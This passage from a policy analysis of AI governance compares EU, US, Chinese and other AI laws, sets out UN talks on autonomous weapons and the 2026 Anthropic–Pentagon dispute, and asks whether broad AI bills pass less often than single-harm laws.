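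After adoption, lawmakers can treat the tiers separately. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the 2026 amendment, reports that the amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems by 12 or 16 months, added two bans and rolled back nothing already in force. Enforcement is also divided between the European Commission, which supervises general-purpose models, and national authorities, which handle most of the rest. Lawmakers could delete the ban on social scoring without affecting how developers test for loss of control. The law therefore satisfies Tinbergen's rule reasonably well, since it has several instruments and lawmakers can set each one separately.

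The tiers share definitions of an "AI system" and of who counts as its provider, so changing one definition affects several tiers at once. They are also somewhat linked politically, because reopening the Act to fix one tier gives opponents of another a chance to seek changes to it.

The tier for systemic risk bundles harms more tightly. There the Code applies one procedure, to one group of developers, for bioweapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and manipulation. Developers can set different limits for each risk, but the shared procedure suits loss of control and help with weapons better than manipulation, which also depends on smaller models and on platforms. Because the EU also has rules on deepfakes and elections, the Code's treatment of manipulation is better described as a partial measure against misinformation than as a clear mismatch.

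### Counting risks in hundreds of documents

Five texts are too few to show which harms lawmakers usually leave out. To try to find out, researchers at MIT and CSET ran a pilot in 2025. They compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify over 950 more, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* has since grown to more than 1,000 documents, most of them American.

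*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed analysis. It covers 684 federal documents, including bills that never passed, whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. For each of 24 risks, the model had marked each document as not mentioning the risk, mentioning it briefly, or covering it in detail, which usually meant at least a paragraph describing specific measures. The table shows the categories closest to the three harms, with the most and least mentioned categories for comparison.

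| Risk category | Documents that mention it | Documents that cover it in detail |
|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems and attacks on them | 332 | 73 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 50 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 48 |
| False or misleading information | 91 | 25 |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 10 |
| Unfair concentration of power and benefits | 21 | 1 |
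| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 0 |
| Interactions among many AI agents | 9 | 1 |
| Welfare and rights of AI systems | 0 | 0 |

Only about one document in 18 mentioned AI pursuing its own goals, the category closest to misaligned superintelligence. The same number mentioned environmental harm, and more than three times as many mentioned disinformation. There is little sign, at least among federal documents, that worry about superintelligence crowded out present harms. Several present harms did receive little attention, including inequality and poorer jobs, which 36 documents mentioned and seven covered in detail.

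Some of the categories bundle different harms. The weapons category covers autonomous weapons, malware and biological agents, so its count doesn't show how many documents dealt with autonomous weapons. Disinformation and surveillance also share a category. The paper's appendix swaps the descriptions of the weapons and fraud categories. This is probably just an error in the table, but if the model used the swapped descriptions, the weapons figures would be 160 and 62.

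The paper's counts for all 24 risks add up to 2,628 mentions, or about 3.8 per document, but only 796 cases of detailed coverage, or about 1.2 per document. Federal documents thus tend to name several risks but propose detailed measures for about one of them. A few very broad documents could be raising these averages, but the averages still suggest that federal texts bundle risks more in their lists of concerns than in their measures.

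These counts are an approximate measure of how much attention each risk received in writing. The MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that the model tends to count a risk as covered whenever a document uses governance language, which would inflate the figures. Every document counts equally, so a section of a flood forecasting act that suggests AI as a research topic for a fellowship programme weighs as much as a major executive order. The sample excludes state laws such as SB 53 and most general laws that apply to AI but weren't written for it. Only 20% of the documents that mention AI fraud also mention finance, which a panel of 272 experts rated as extremely vulnerable to it, but banks already have to follow many general rules about fraud.

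A different selection of texts gives a different ranking. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a 2026 forum post by a single author, scored 21 prominent instruments against 29 risks. A text earned 1 point for a risk it only acknowledged in a preamble or principle, 2 if it had specific provisions, and 3 if it also had enforcement. The average was 0.64. Alignment and control ranked first among eight groups of risks, at 1.04, ahead of information risks at 0.62 and economic ones at 0.30. The post selected instruments partly for their relevance to frontier AI and included companies' own safety policies, which concentrate on that subject. Anthropic's policy scored 2.3 on alignment and control, and the EU AI Act 1.3. Because only one person did the scoring, small differences mean little, but the contrast with the federal documents is too large for scoring alone to explain. Loss of control gets much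 of the attention in texts about frontier models and very little elsewhere.

When the risks were grouped, only 2% of the scores reached 3, almost all of them for the EU AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act. The Digital Services Act, which is not an AI law, requires the largest online platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate. It therefore binds companies that can stop a forged recording from spreading, whichever tool made it.

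## Why do most AI laws leave out autonomous weapons?

In July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned the Security Council about disinformation, the existential risks that AI developers had themselves warned of, and weapons that kill without human control, which he wanted states to ban by 2026. Campaigners also treat these harms together. The Future of Life Institute, known for its work on extinction risk, published an open letter against autonomous weapons in 2015.

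Legislators mostly keep autonomous weapons out of AI laws, mainly because governments had settled who makes the rules for war long before AI became a concern. The EU AI Act, for example, exempts military systems, and California's SB 53 exempts lawful federal activity.

### Exclusions older than the technology

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2* reproduces, exempts AI systems that people sell or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption covers private arms companies as well as armies. According to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, negotiators settled the exemption in the final stages of their talks, and national security is difficult to tell apart from public security. The distinction matters because the Act covers ordinary policing, and a police force and an intelligence agency may use the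 same facial recognition software.

The EU AI Act's preamble, which appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, gives two reasons for exempting military AI. Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves national security to each member state, and public international law already governs military force and is "the more appropriate legal framework". The exemption therefore reflects limits on the EU's powers, and the Act would have needed it whatever its title.

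The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, had even less choice. Its founding statute of 1949 excludes national defence, and so does its convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024.

The UN General Assembly could have covered autonomous weapons in its AI resolutions, since it can discuss any weapon. Its first broad resolution on AI, proposed by the United States and adopted without a vote in March 2024, promotes "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems, but only in the non-military domain. A 2025 resolution creating a scientific panel on AI has the same limit. States discuss autonomous weapons in the First Committee, the Assembly's disarmament body, where they regularly disagree about them. Adding weapons to the general resolution would probably have prevented unanimous support, much as adding unpopular measures defeated the package in the invented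 legislature.

The negotiators are also different. Ministries for digital affairs and consumer protection write AI acts, while disarmament diplomats and military lawyers handle weapons and try to keep the subject in their own forum. According to a machine transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia told a preparatory meeting in Geneva in September 2026 that discussing autonomous weapons anywhere else was counterproductive. South Africa, which wants a treaty that Russia opposes, also warned against moving the subject. South Korea and India wanted a forum that included the major military powers. This is close to what Baumgartner and Jones call a policy monopoly, and the shared label "AI safety" has done little to break it.

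### Twelve years of weapons talks

Countries discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. The newest protocol, on explosives left behind after a war, dates from 2003. The parties held informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons from 2014 to 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts.

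In 2023 the states in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) asked its Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts were to draft the content of an agreement without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, wrote a draft and revised it during 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report describes what makes a weapon autonomous, affirms that humanitarian law applies, calls for human judgment and control, and lists ways to reduce risk and keep people accountable.

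Many states want a treaty with two tiers. The first would ban weapons that nobody can use lawfully, such as those whose effects their operators cannot predict. The second would regulate the rest, for example by limiting their targets, the area they cover and how long they run. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles would be regulated, because it attacks only missiles, close to the ship, and the crew can switch it off. A swarm of drones sent over a city to find fighters by their appearance could be banned. France told the September meeting that the experts' report kept this two-tier approach.

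States disagree about whether the two tiers would add anything to existing law. International humanitarian law already requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to avoid excessive civilian harm. Russia said it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. The United States wanted more work on how existing law applies and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Austria replied that without common rules every state would interpret the law for itself.

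A ban on weapons that can't comply with the law forbids little that is now permitted. Its value would be an agreed test for identifying them. Banning all autonomous weapons that target people would be a larger change. In its briefing *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, complains that the experts' draft did not address such weapons. The coalition's priority resembles that of the public in the nine-country survey, who objected on moral grounds mainly to the system that kills with no human involved.

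Austria also told the September meeting that a few delegations had demanded deletions and large changes at the last minute.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

Most states wanted to go further. On 29 October 2026 the First Committee voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for a resolution calling on the CCW to "advance to negotiations". The five opponents were the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia had opposed a similar resolution in December 2024.

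That count overstates support for a treaty, because the resolution asked for "an instrument", which need not be binding. Automated Decision Research, which monitors states' positions, counts 130 states that have at some time favoured a binding instrument. It found only 76 ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, 70 of them parties to the CCW. These states had endorsed versions of the text from before the deletions made in the final session.

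The CCW's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Its parties decide by consensus, so one state can block a proposal. The starting draft provided for negotiations on a protocol, with 15 days of talks in 2027 and 15 in 2028. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the wording changed over the last two days:

- The protocol became a "framework protocol", a term that nobody seemed able to explain, and then a protocol again.
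- It became an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, "with the presumption of a protocol", and then the presumption disappeared.
- At about two on Saturday morning the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
- By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but an Associated Press report on ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), describes the same outcome. The experts have two more years to work on an agreement. The parties will not decide whether it binds them until the drafting ends, according to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called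 this "a significant step forward" in a statement reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The negotiations on autonomous weapons dealt with a single, precisely named harm in a specialised forum, and the text still lost its strongest provisions, so bundling can't explain the loss. The consensus requirement explains most of it, because the state that wants the fewest restrictions can hold out until the text suits it. Separate treatment has given autonomous weapons expert attention and an agreed description, but it has not yet produced a rule.

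The CCW also lets parties start negotiations without facing a veto. Under Article 8, any party can propose a protocol, and Stop Killer Robots calculates that the UN must convene a negotiating conference if 65 parties agree. The 70 parties that were ready to negotiate would be enough if they all agreed. But a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States and Russia could stay out.

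### The Pentagon's own rule

Without a treaty, the limits on American autonomous weapons come mainly from the general law of war and the Defense Department's Directive 3000.09. The January 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons twice, once before development and once before use, but the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. Some defensive systems that people supervise, such as those protecting bases from missiles, do not need the review.

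The directive does quite well on the test of fit used for the other policy instruments, because it binds the people who buy and use the weapons and takes effect before anyone fires them. Its weaknesses are that the department that wrote it can change it without asking Congress, and that outsiders seldom learn how strictly officials apply it.

### One model, two sets of rules

Separate rules worked well enough when weapons were distinct objects. A company can now sell the same general model to a hospital and an army, and the rules that apply depend on how each buyer uses it.

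| Use of the model | EU AI Act | CCW weapons talks |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding which hospital patients need care first | Applies | Outside their subject |
| Ranking targets for an officer who approves each strike | Exempts this use | Outside their subject, because a person makes the decision |
| Steering a drone that selects and attacks targets itself | Exempts this use | Within their subject, but no binding rule exists yet |

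The middle case is the easiest to overlook. An officer with seconds to check each name on a long list may approve nearly all of them, yet the weapon used is not autonomous. Stop Killer Robots cites reports linking a broader range of military AI to serious civilian harm in Iran and Gaza. Humanitarian law applies to such strikes, but it places duties on states and commanders and does not require a software company to test whether its model can distinguish fighters from civilians.

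The gap is narrower than the table suggests for models also sold to civilians. Under the recital behind the EU's exemption, a system with both military and civilian purposes stays within the Act, and the duties on the most capable general models apply to the model itself. When a laboratory tests such a model for loss of control, the tests therefore also cover the model its military customers use. But the exemption would cover a version the laboratory built only for an army.

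### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon had a dispute that neither set of rules settled. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon, including for classified work, under terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded that the company permit all lawful uses.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but objected that today's frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. Pentagon officials replied that they had no interest in either use, and that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out.

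Each side had a reasonable point. Few people would want a company to choose a democracy's military operations, and Anthropic is not accountable to voters. But "lawful" is a weak limit where legislators have passed no specific law. The directive allows autonomous weapons that pass its review, so a promise to obey the law and department policy does not guarantee that a person will be in charge of each attack.

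On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced that it would treat the company as a supply chain risk, a category meant for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. That night OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The published wording barred its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or Defense Department policy requires human control, and cited Directive 3000.09. OpenAI said the contract fixed those standards as they stood at the time, so later policy changes would not loosen them.

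Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law.

A private contract had become the most specific limit on using this model in autonomous weapons. It applied at the right point, before any weapon existed, and bound a party that understood the model's faults. But it covered only one supplier, and the Pentagon found another within a day.

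The quarrel also offers some evidence of spillover. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" over a restriction on weapons, which has nothing to do with content moderation. The person who spoke to Semafor in 2024 had feared that AI safety would be described in nearly those words. But one president's attack on one company is weak evidence about a label, and the Pentagon's stated objection was about who controls military operations.

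Congress does not need a treaty to decide what American forces may buy. It could set such limits in a law on military purchases that covers target lists as well as autonomous weapons, without changing general AI legislation. The law would still face the partisan division over autonomous weapons that Jacobson and colleagues found among state legislators.

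## Do broad AI packages pass less often than single-harm laws?

The House of Representatives took a small step towards such a law in July 2026, when it voted 216 to 212 for its version of the yearly defence bill. One provision would make the Pentagon update its directive on autonomous weapons to keep commanders responsible for AI-driven force, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). At about $1.15 trillion, the bill is one of the largest packages Congress considers, but its contents belong together because one department spends the money. The narrow margin is weak evidence of how members view weapons rules, since they were voting on the whole bill.

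If putting dissimilar AI harms into one law makes it harder to pass, broad bills should fail more often than single-harm bills that are equally strict and go through the same legislature. Most of the evidence on bundling can't test this well, because real bills usually differ in strictness, how many companies they burden and the voting rules they face, and any of these can decide whether a bill passes.

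### Four packages outside the United States

The EU AI Act is the largest AI package any legislature has adopted. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and the European Parliament approved it in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. It nearly failed in late 2023, when France, Germany and Italy resisted one part of it, the binding rules for general-purpose models. Negotiators kept those rules by making them lighter for most models and stricter for the most capable, and the rest of the package survived.

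South Korea's National Assembly merged 19 bills into its AI Basic Act and passed it on 26 December 2024, with 260 of the 264 members present in favour. The Act combines support for the AI industry with labelling rules for generated content, duties for "high-impact" uses and safety duties for the largest models. It exempts AI used only for defence or national security. The support for industry gave companies a reason to want the law, much as research money attracted scientists to nanotechnology, and low penalties made the duties easier to accept. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to collect fines for at least a year after the law took effect in January 2026.

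Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act never became law. The government introduced it in June 2022 as the third part of Bill C-27, whose other two parts reformed privacy law. The Speaker of the House of Commons found the AI part different enough to need its own vote at second reading, and both votes succeeded. A committee then reviewed the bill in order, starting with privacy, and stalled in a dispute over a new tribunal. It had not finished the privacy part when Justin Trudeau announced his resignation in January 2025 and the suspension of Parliament ended every unfinished government bill.

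Bundling probably delayed the AI part, which had to wait behind the privacy part. But the AI part also had its own problems. Critics complained that the government had consulted too few people and left most of the content to later regulations, and the minister proposed extensive amendments more than a year after introducing it. South Korea's Assembly passed its AI Act twelve days after impeaching the president, so a change of leader doesn't always stop a bill.

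In July 2024 Britain's new Labour government promised requirements only for developers of the most powerful AI models. Ministers put off the planned bill, reportedly in part to stay close to the Trump administration, and by June 2025 they were planning a wider one that would also deal with copyright. The House of Lords had just spent weeks trying to add protection for artists to an unrelated data bill, so a narrow AI bill would very likely have attracted the same amendments. At the end of 2025 the government had published neither version. Widening the bill delayed it, but legislators may also broaden a narrow bill if they see it as their only chance to act on AI.

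### China's separate rules

China has regulated AI one topic at a time. The Cyberspace Administration of China led the development of rules on recommendation algorithms (effective March 2022), deepfakes and other "deep synthesis" content (January 2023), public generative AI services (August 2023), and labels for AI-made content (September 2025). The State Council included a general AI law in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it.

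The sequence shows how quickly a government can act on separate topics and reuse what it has already built. The 2022 rules created a registry of algorithms, and the 2023 rules on generative AI required many providers to use the same registry. But the sequence is weak evidence on passage, because agencies issue these regulations without a vote in parliament, so they need no coalition and no bloc can defeat them.

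China has separate AI laws, but a content regulator leads most of the work, so the laws rely on similar policy instruments, such as registration, labels and duties to keep out forbidden material. These can reduce some deception, but they also serve censorship. None of the four laws governs autonomous weapons or is mainly about loss of control.

### Narrow laws with few opponents

The best-known American success is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a single-harm law that makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent, whether the images are real or AI-made. It also requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Senate passed it without opposition in February 2025, the House passed it 409 to 2 in April, and President Trump signed it in May.

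The Senate had already passed the same measure in December 2024, and negotiators then put it into a spending package of more than 1,500 pages. Trump and Elon Musk attacked the package for reasons unrelated to deepfakes, the House passed a much shorter one without it, and the measure expired when that Congress ended. Sponsors reintroduced it alone in the next Congress, and it became law in about four months. Few other cases allow such a close comparison of the same text inside and outside a package, although Melania Trump's campaign for the bill in the new Congress may also have helped it pass.

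Other bills have not become law despite being narrow. In May 2024 a Senate committee approved a ban on deceptive AI-made content about federal candidates, but the full Senate never voted on it. In July 2026 members of both chambers introduced the AI Ads Act, which would apply an existing ban on impersonating campaigns to AI-made content. Political advertising has many defenders, including some sitting members of Congress, and the First Amendment protects much of it, whereas nobody in Congress wants to defend people who publish fake nude images of their classmates.

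The same contrast appears among the states. By the end of 2025 nearly every state had some law against sexual deepfakes, and more than half had one on election deepfakes. But in August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws on election deepfakes, one because it restricted free speech and the other because federal law shields platforms from liability for users' posts. Both laws would still count as successes in a tally of laws passed.

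In the European Union, a single-harm ban became law inside a package. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, mainly to postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, whose technical standards were late. In January 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok caused an outcry by producing sexualised images of real women and of children at users' request. Legislators then added to the package a ban on "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes, and on systems that generate child sexual abuse material.

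The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, while the high-risk duties now begin in December 2027 for most systems and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Without the amendment, most of those duties would have started on 2 August 2026, so legislators had a firm deadline. Including the ban in the amendment let it move quickly and gave people who disliked the postponement something to vote for. A separate proposal would have had to start from the beginning, with no deadline. Here bundling probably helped the single-harm rule pass, in exchange for a delay to duties covering several other harms.

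### What the state counts can tell

American states have the most bills to compare. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, counted about 1,200 AI bills in all 50 states in 2025, of which about 145, or one in eight, became law. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, followed about 210 bills that would have affected how private companies develop or use AI. About 20 of those, or one in ten, passed. The larger count includes bills that most companies would not notice, such as those creating study committees or setting rules for a state's own agencies.

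Both ratios make popular narrow subjects look less successful than they are, because those subjects attract duplicate bills. If five legislators in a state each introduce a bill on sexual deepfakes and the chamber passes one, the success rate is 20%, although the state has adopted what all five wanted. A single comprehensive act that passes has a rate of 100%. The share of states with a law on the subject is a better guide, and on that measure sexual deepfakes are far ahead of any comprehensive act.

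The comprehensive acts fared poorly. Colorado passed the first in 2024, covering AI used in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill in March 2025. Connecticut's senate passed broad bills in 2024 and 2025, but its house let both die. Colorado's legislators postponed their act and then, in May 2026, replaced it with one that only requires notices, according to a report cited in Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

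The Colorado and Virginia measures are weak evidence against bundling because they mainly addressed a single harm, algorithmic discrimination. They were broad because they applied to employers, lenders, landlords, hospitals and the companies that supplied their software, all of which could lobby against them. A law that covers only one harm can therefore still draw many opponents if it regulates many kinds of business. A frontier AI law that combined bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would regulate perhaps a dozen firms. Studies that only label laws "broad" or "narrow" will mix up the range of harms a law covers with the range of businesses it regulates.

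### Two California bills on the same harm

California's two frontier AI bills are a good test of what besides breadth can decide a bill's fate, because Senator Scott Wiener introduced both and both went to Governor Gavin Newsom. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. Both bills targeted catastrophic damage from the largest models, protected whistleblowers, and planned a public computing cluster.

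| Duty on a large developer | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Be able to shut the model down completely | None comparable |
| Before release | Hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a summary of the risk assessment |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Largest penalty | Up to 10% of the cost of the training compute, more for repeat violations | $1 million |

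SB 1047 and SB 53 differ mainly in strictness. For a model trained with $200 million of compute, SB 1047's penalty for a first violation could have reached $20 million, twenty times SB 53's maximum. A researcher who recorded only each bill's subject would count one failure and one success for the same harm.

In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 was too narrow. He argued that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of where people used them, and that small specialised models might be just as dangerous. In the weeks before the veto he had signed 17 other bills on generative AI, including the two election deepfake laws that the court later struck down. Narrowness may not have been his real reason, since he later signed SB 53, which also applies only to the largest models. Companies had lobbied hard against SB 1047, and a governor may find it easier to call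 a bill too narrow than too costly for an industry based in the state.

Other things also changed between the two bills. Newsom appointed a panel of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency and incident reporting. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only lukewarm support after amendments, endorsed SB 53. Congress had tried and failed to stop states from regulating AI, which left California freer to act.

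### The 269-page draft

Congress has tried a broad package and several narrower bills within one year, with some of the same sponsors. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft's four titles cover frontier AI, the workforce, cybersecurity, and research and international cooperation, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

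Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a frontier title that resembled the Illinois law, including its audits and $500 million revenue threshold, but with penalties of up to $1 million a day. *House Lawmakers Release Discussion Draft of Federal AI Governance Framework*, a summary by the National Association of Counties (NACo), reports that the workforce title would make employers disclose when AI was a major factor in a mass layoff. The cybersecurity title would extend a 2015 law on sharing threat information through fiscal year 2035. Opponents of the federal cybersecurity agency had been holding up a long renewal, so the draft gave the renewal another way to pass.

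The draft also included a three-year preemption provision, under which federal law would override state laws on how companies develop AI models, but states could still regulate how people use them. Reactions came within hours, mostly from groups that wanted more regulation. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) and Roll Call collected many of these reactions.

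| Part of the draft | Who objected | Objection |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and data sharing | NetChoice, a technology industry group | They could expose trade secrets and private records |
| Enforcement | Public Citizen, a consumer group | The draft provides no federal staff to do it |
| Preemption | Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Alliance for Secure AI, both focused on AI safety; the Tech Oversight Project | States could no longer act on harms that Congress neglects |
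| The draft as a whole | Unions of teachers and flight attendants | It favours the AI industry over workers and blocks state laws |

A House Democratic commission on AI also opposed the draft on the day of its release, and Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called federal preemption a "non-starter". The Alliance for Secure AI praised the attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control but still opposed the draft over preemption. The package in the invented legislature failed in the same way. The draft also failed to win over unions, even though it had a whole title on workers.

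However, the sponsors included the disputed preemption measure in exchange for stricter duties, not because anyone had confused one AI harm with another. Many companies want preemption so that they can follow one set of rules instead of fifty. Preemption had done worse without such an exchange. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a tax and spending bill, and a second attempt in that year's defence bill also failed. Tying preemption to frontier rules at least attracted six sponsors from both parties.

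The exchange also linked harms that the frontier title treated separately. Trahan's office said the draft would override part of a California law on watermarking AI-made content. A deal whose main benefit was protection against catastrophe would have overridden, for three years, a state rule that might help people recognise fakes. Similar trades could happen in a bill that never used the words "AI safety".

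### Taking the package apart

On 23 July the sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of the larger draft. It dropped the workforce and cybersecurity titles and dealt with audits, incident reports and risk management for the most advanced models. In Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), two sponsors call the approach "targeted", and a third, Suhas Subramanyam, says Congress needs a bill "that can actually pass". In the same press release, the sponsors promise a uniform national standard for transparency, audits and the reporting of catastrophic risk, so they had not given up preemption on those subjects.

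Some critics softened, as the title of ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) shows. But the bill made little progress. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Subramanyam pressed for a committee session in September and for new language on containing models after the Hugging Face incident. As of September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed only the bill's introduction and its referral to two committees. If the extra titles had been the main obstacle, removing them should have helped more, although two months that included the August recess are a short trial.

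The House science committee went further and split its work into ten bills, which it considered on one day in June. One, which would give the federal centre that tests AI models a basis in law, passed unanimously. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that members put off possible changes to the centre's funding. Rep. Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, welcomed all ten but complained that Republicans had rejected or excluded proposals on young people's use of AI and on data centres. Some of these proposals would have led to a bill being "thrown out altogether". Splitting the package helped the members agree, partly because the harms that divided them got no bill.

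Committee approval has not been enough either. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by 17 September. Leaders control floor time, and many modest bills can wait behind one urgent one. The House did pass a bill that week that would require state regulators to consider, but not to adopt, a standard making data centres pay the full cost of new power. News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026) called the measure "relatively toothless" and the only one Congress could plausibly finish before the November elections.

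### The Senate, the elections and December

In the Senate, strict proposals stalled whether they were broad or narrow. By mid-September, three bills each had one main idea: John Kennedy's AI "kill switch," Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence, and Josh Hawley's safety bill. None had a date for a vote, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Sanders's bill names the harm more precisely than any package does and would bind the right companies early enough, but its demands are about the strictest possible, which is enough reason for it to struggle.

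The Republican leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar made the more serious effort. Their draft would have required developers to design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks, and let the government block the release of unsafe ones, subject to appeal in court. It would also have overridden state laws. Stan (2026), relaying a Reuters report in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, says the main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. No text had appeared by 14 September. Cruz had cancelled an earlier committee session on AI so the committee could focus on children's online safety. In that case one harm took time from another, but not because they shared a label.

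The resignation of a worried Anthropic researcher created an opportunity for these talks. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* cites a Semafor report that the resignation was a large part of what motivated the three senators. But the opportunity came shortly before an election, under a president who had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" that same month. According to the *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* by Lau and colleagues, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two safety bills. On 29 September the White House and leading companies signed a voluntary accord on frontier models, which gave anyone who preferred to wait a reason to do so.

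Democrats then presented plans that separated the harms by remedy. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that on the same day in October, a House Democrat published a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, and the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework on catastrophic risk. Separating the two makes sense because compensation would not remedy a catastrophe.

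In November the Democrats won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* describes promises to investigate AI companies, chips, data centres, surveillance, and platforms' role in elections. An investigation can cover such different subjects more easily than a bill can, because nobody has to vote for all of it at once.

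At the start of December 2026, the frontier safety rules agreed at federal level were still voluntary. Bills that the outgoing Congress leaves unfinished, including the FRONTIER Act, expire on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The new Senate majority is four votes short of the 60 that most bills need to overcome a filibuster, and Trump can veto any bill that passes. Any frontier law will therefore need Republican votes, and the most obvious thing to offer in return is preemption, which many Democrats and safety groups opposed in June.

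## What changed when governments renamed AI safety?

Since January 2025 the American and British governments have renamed AI safety work several times, and in September 2026 President Trump renamed AI itself. If a government changed only a programme's name, people could credit any later difference to the name. This would be a natural experiment, an event that changes something roughly as a researcher would have changed it. The renamings are rough experiments, because ministers who change a name usually want to change something else too. Still, one can list what happened each time to the mandate, staff, budget, tests and legal duties.

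### An order with eight principles

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set out eight principles, including safe and secure systems and privacy. According to Akin Gump's *President Biden Issues Long-Awaited Artificial Intelligence (AI) Executive Order*, the order instructed more than twenty agencies, with deadlines of 30 to 365 days.

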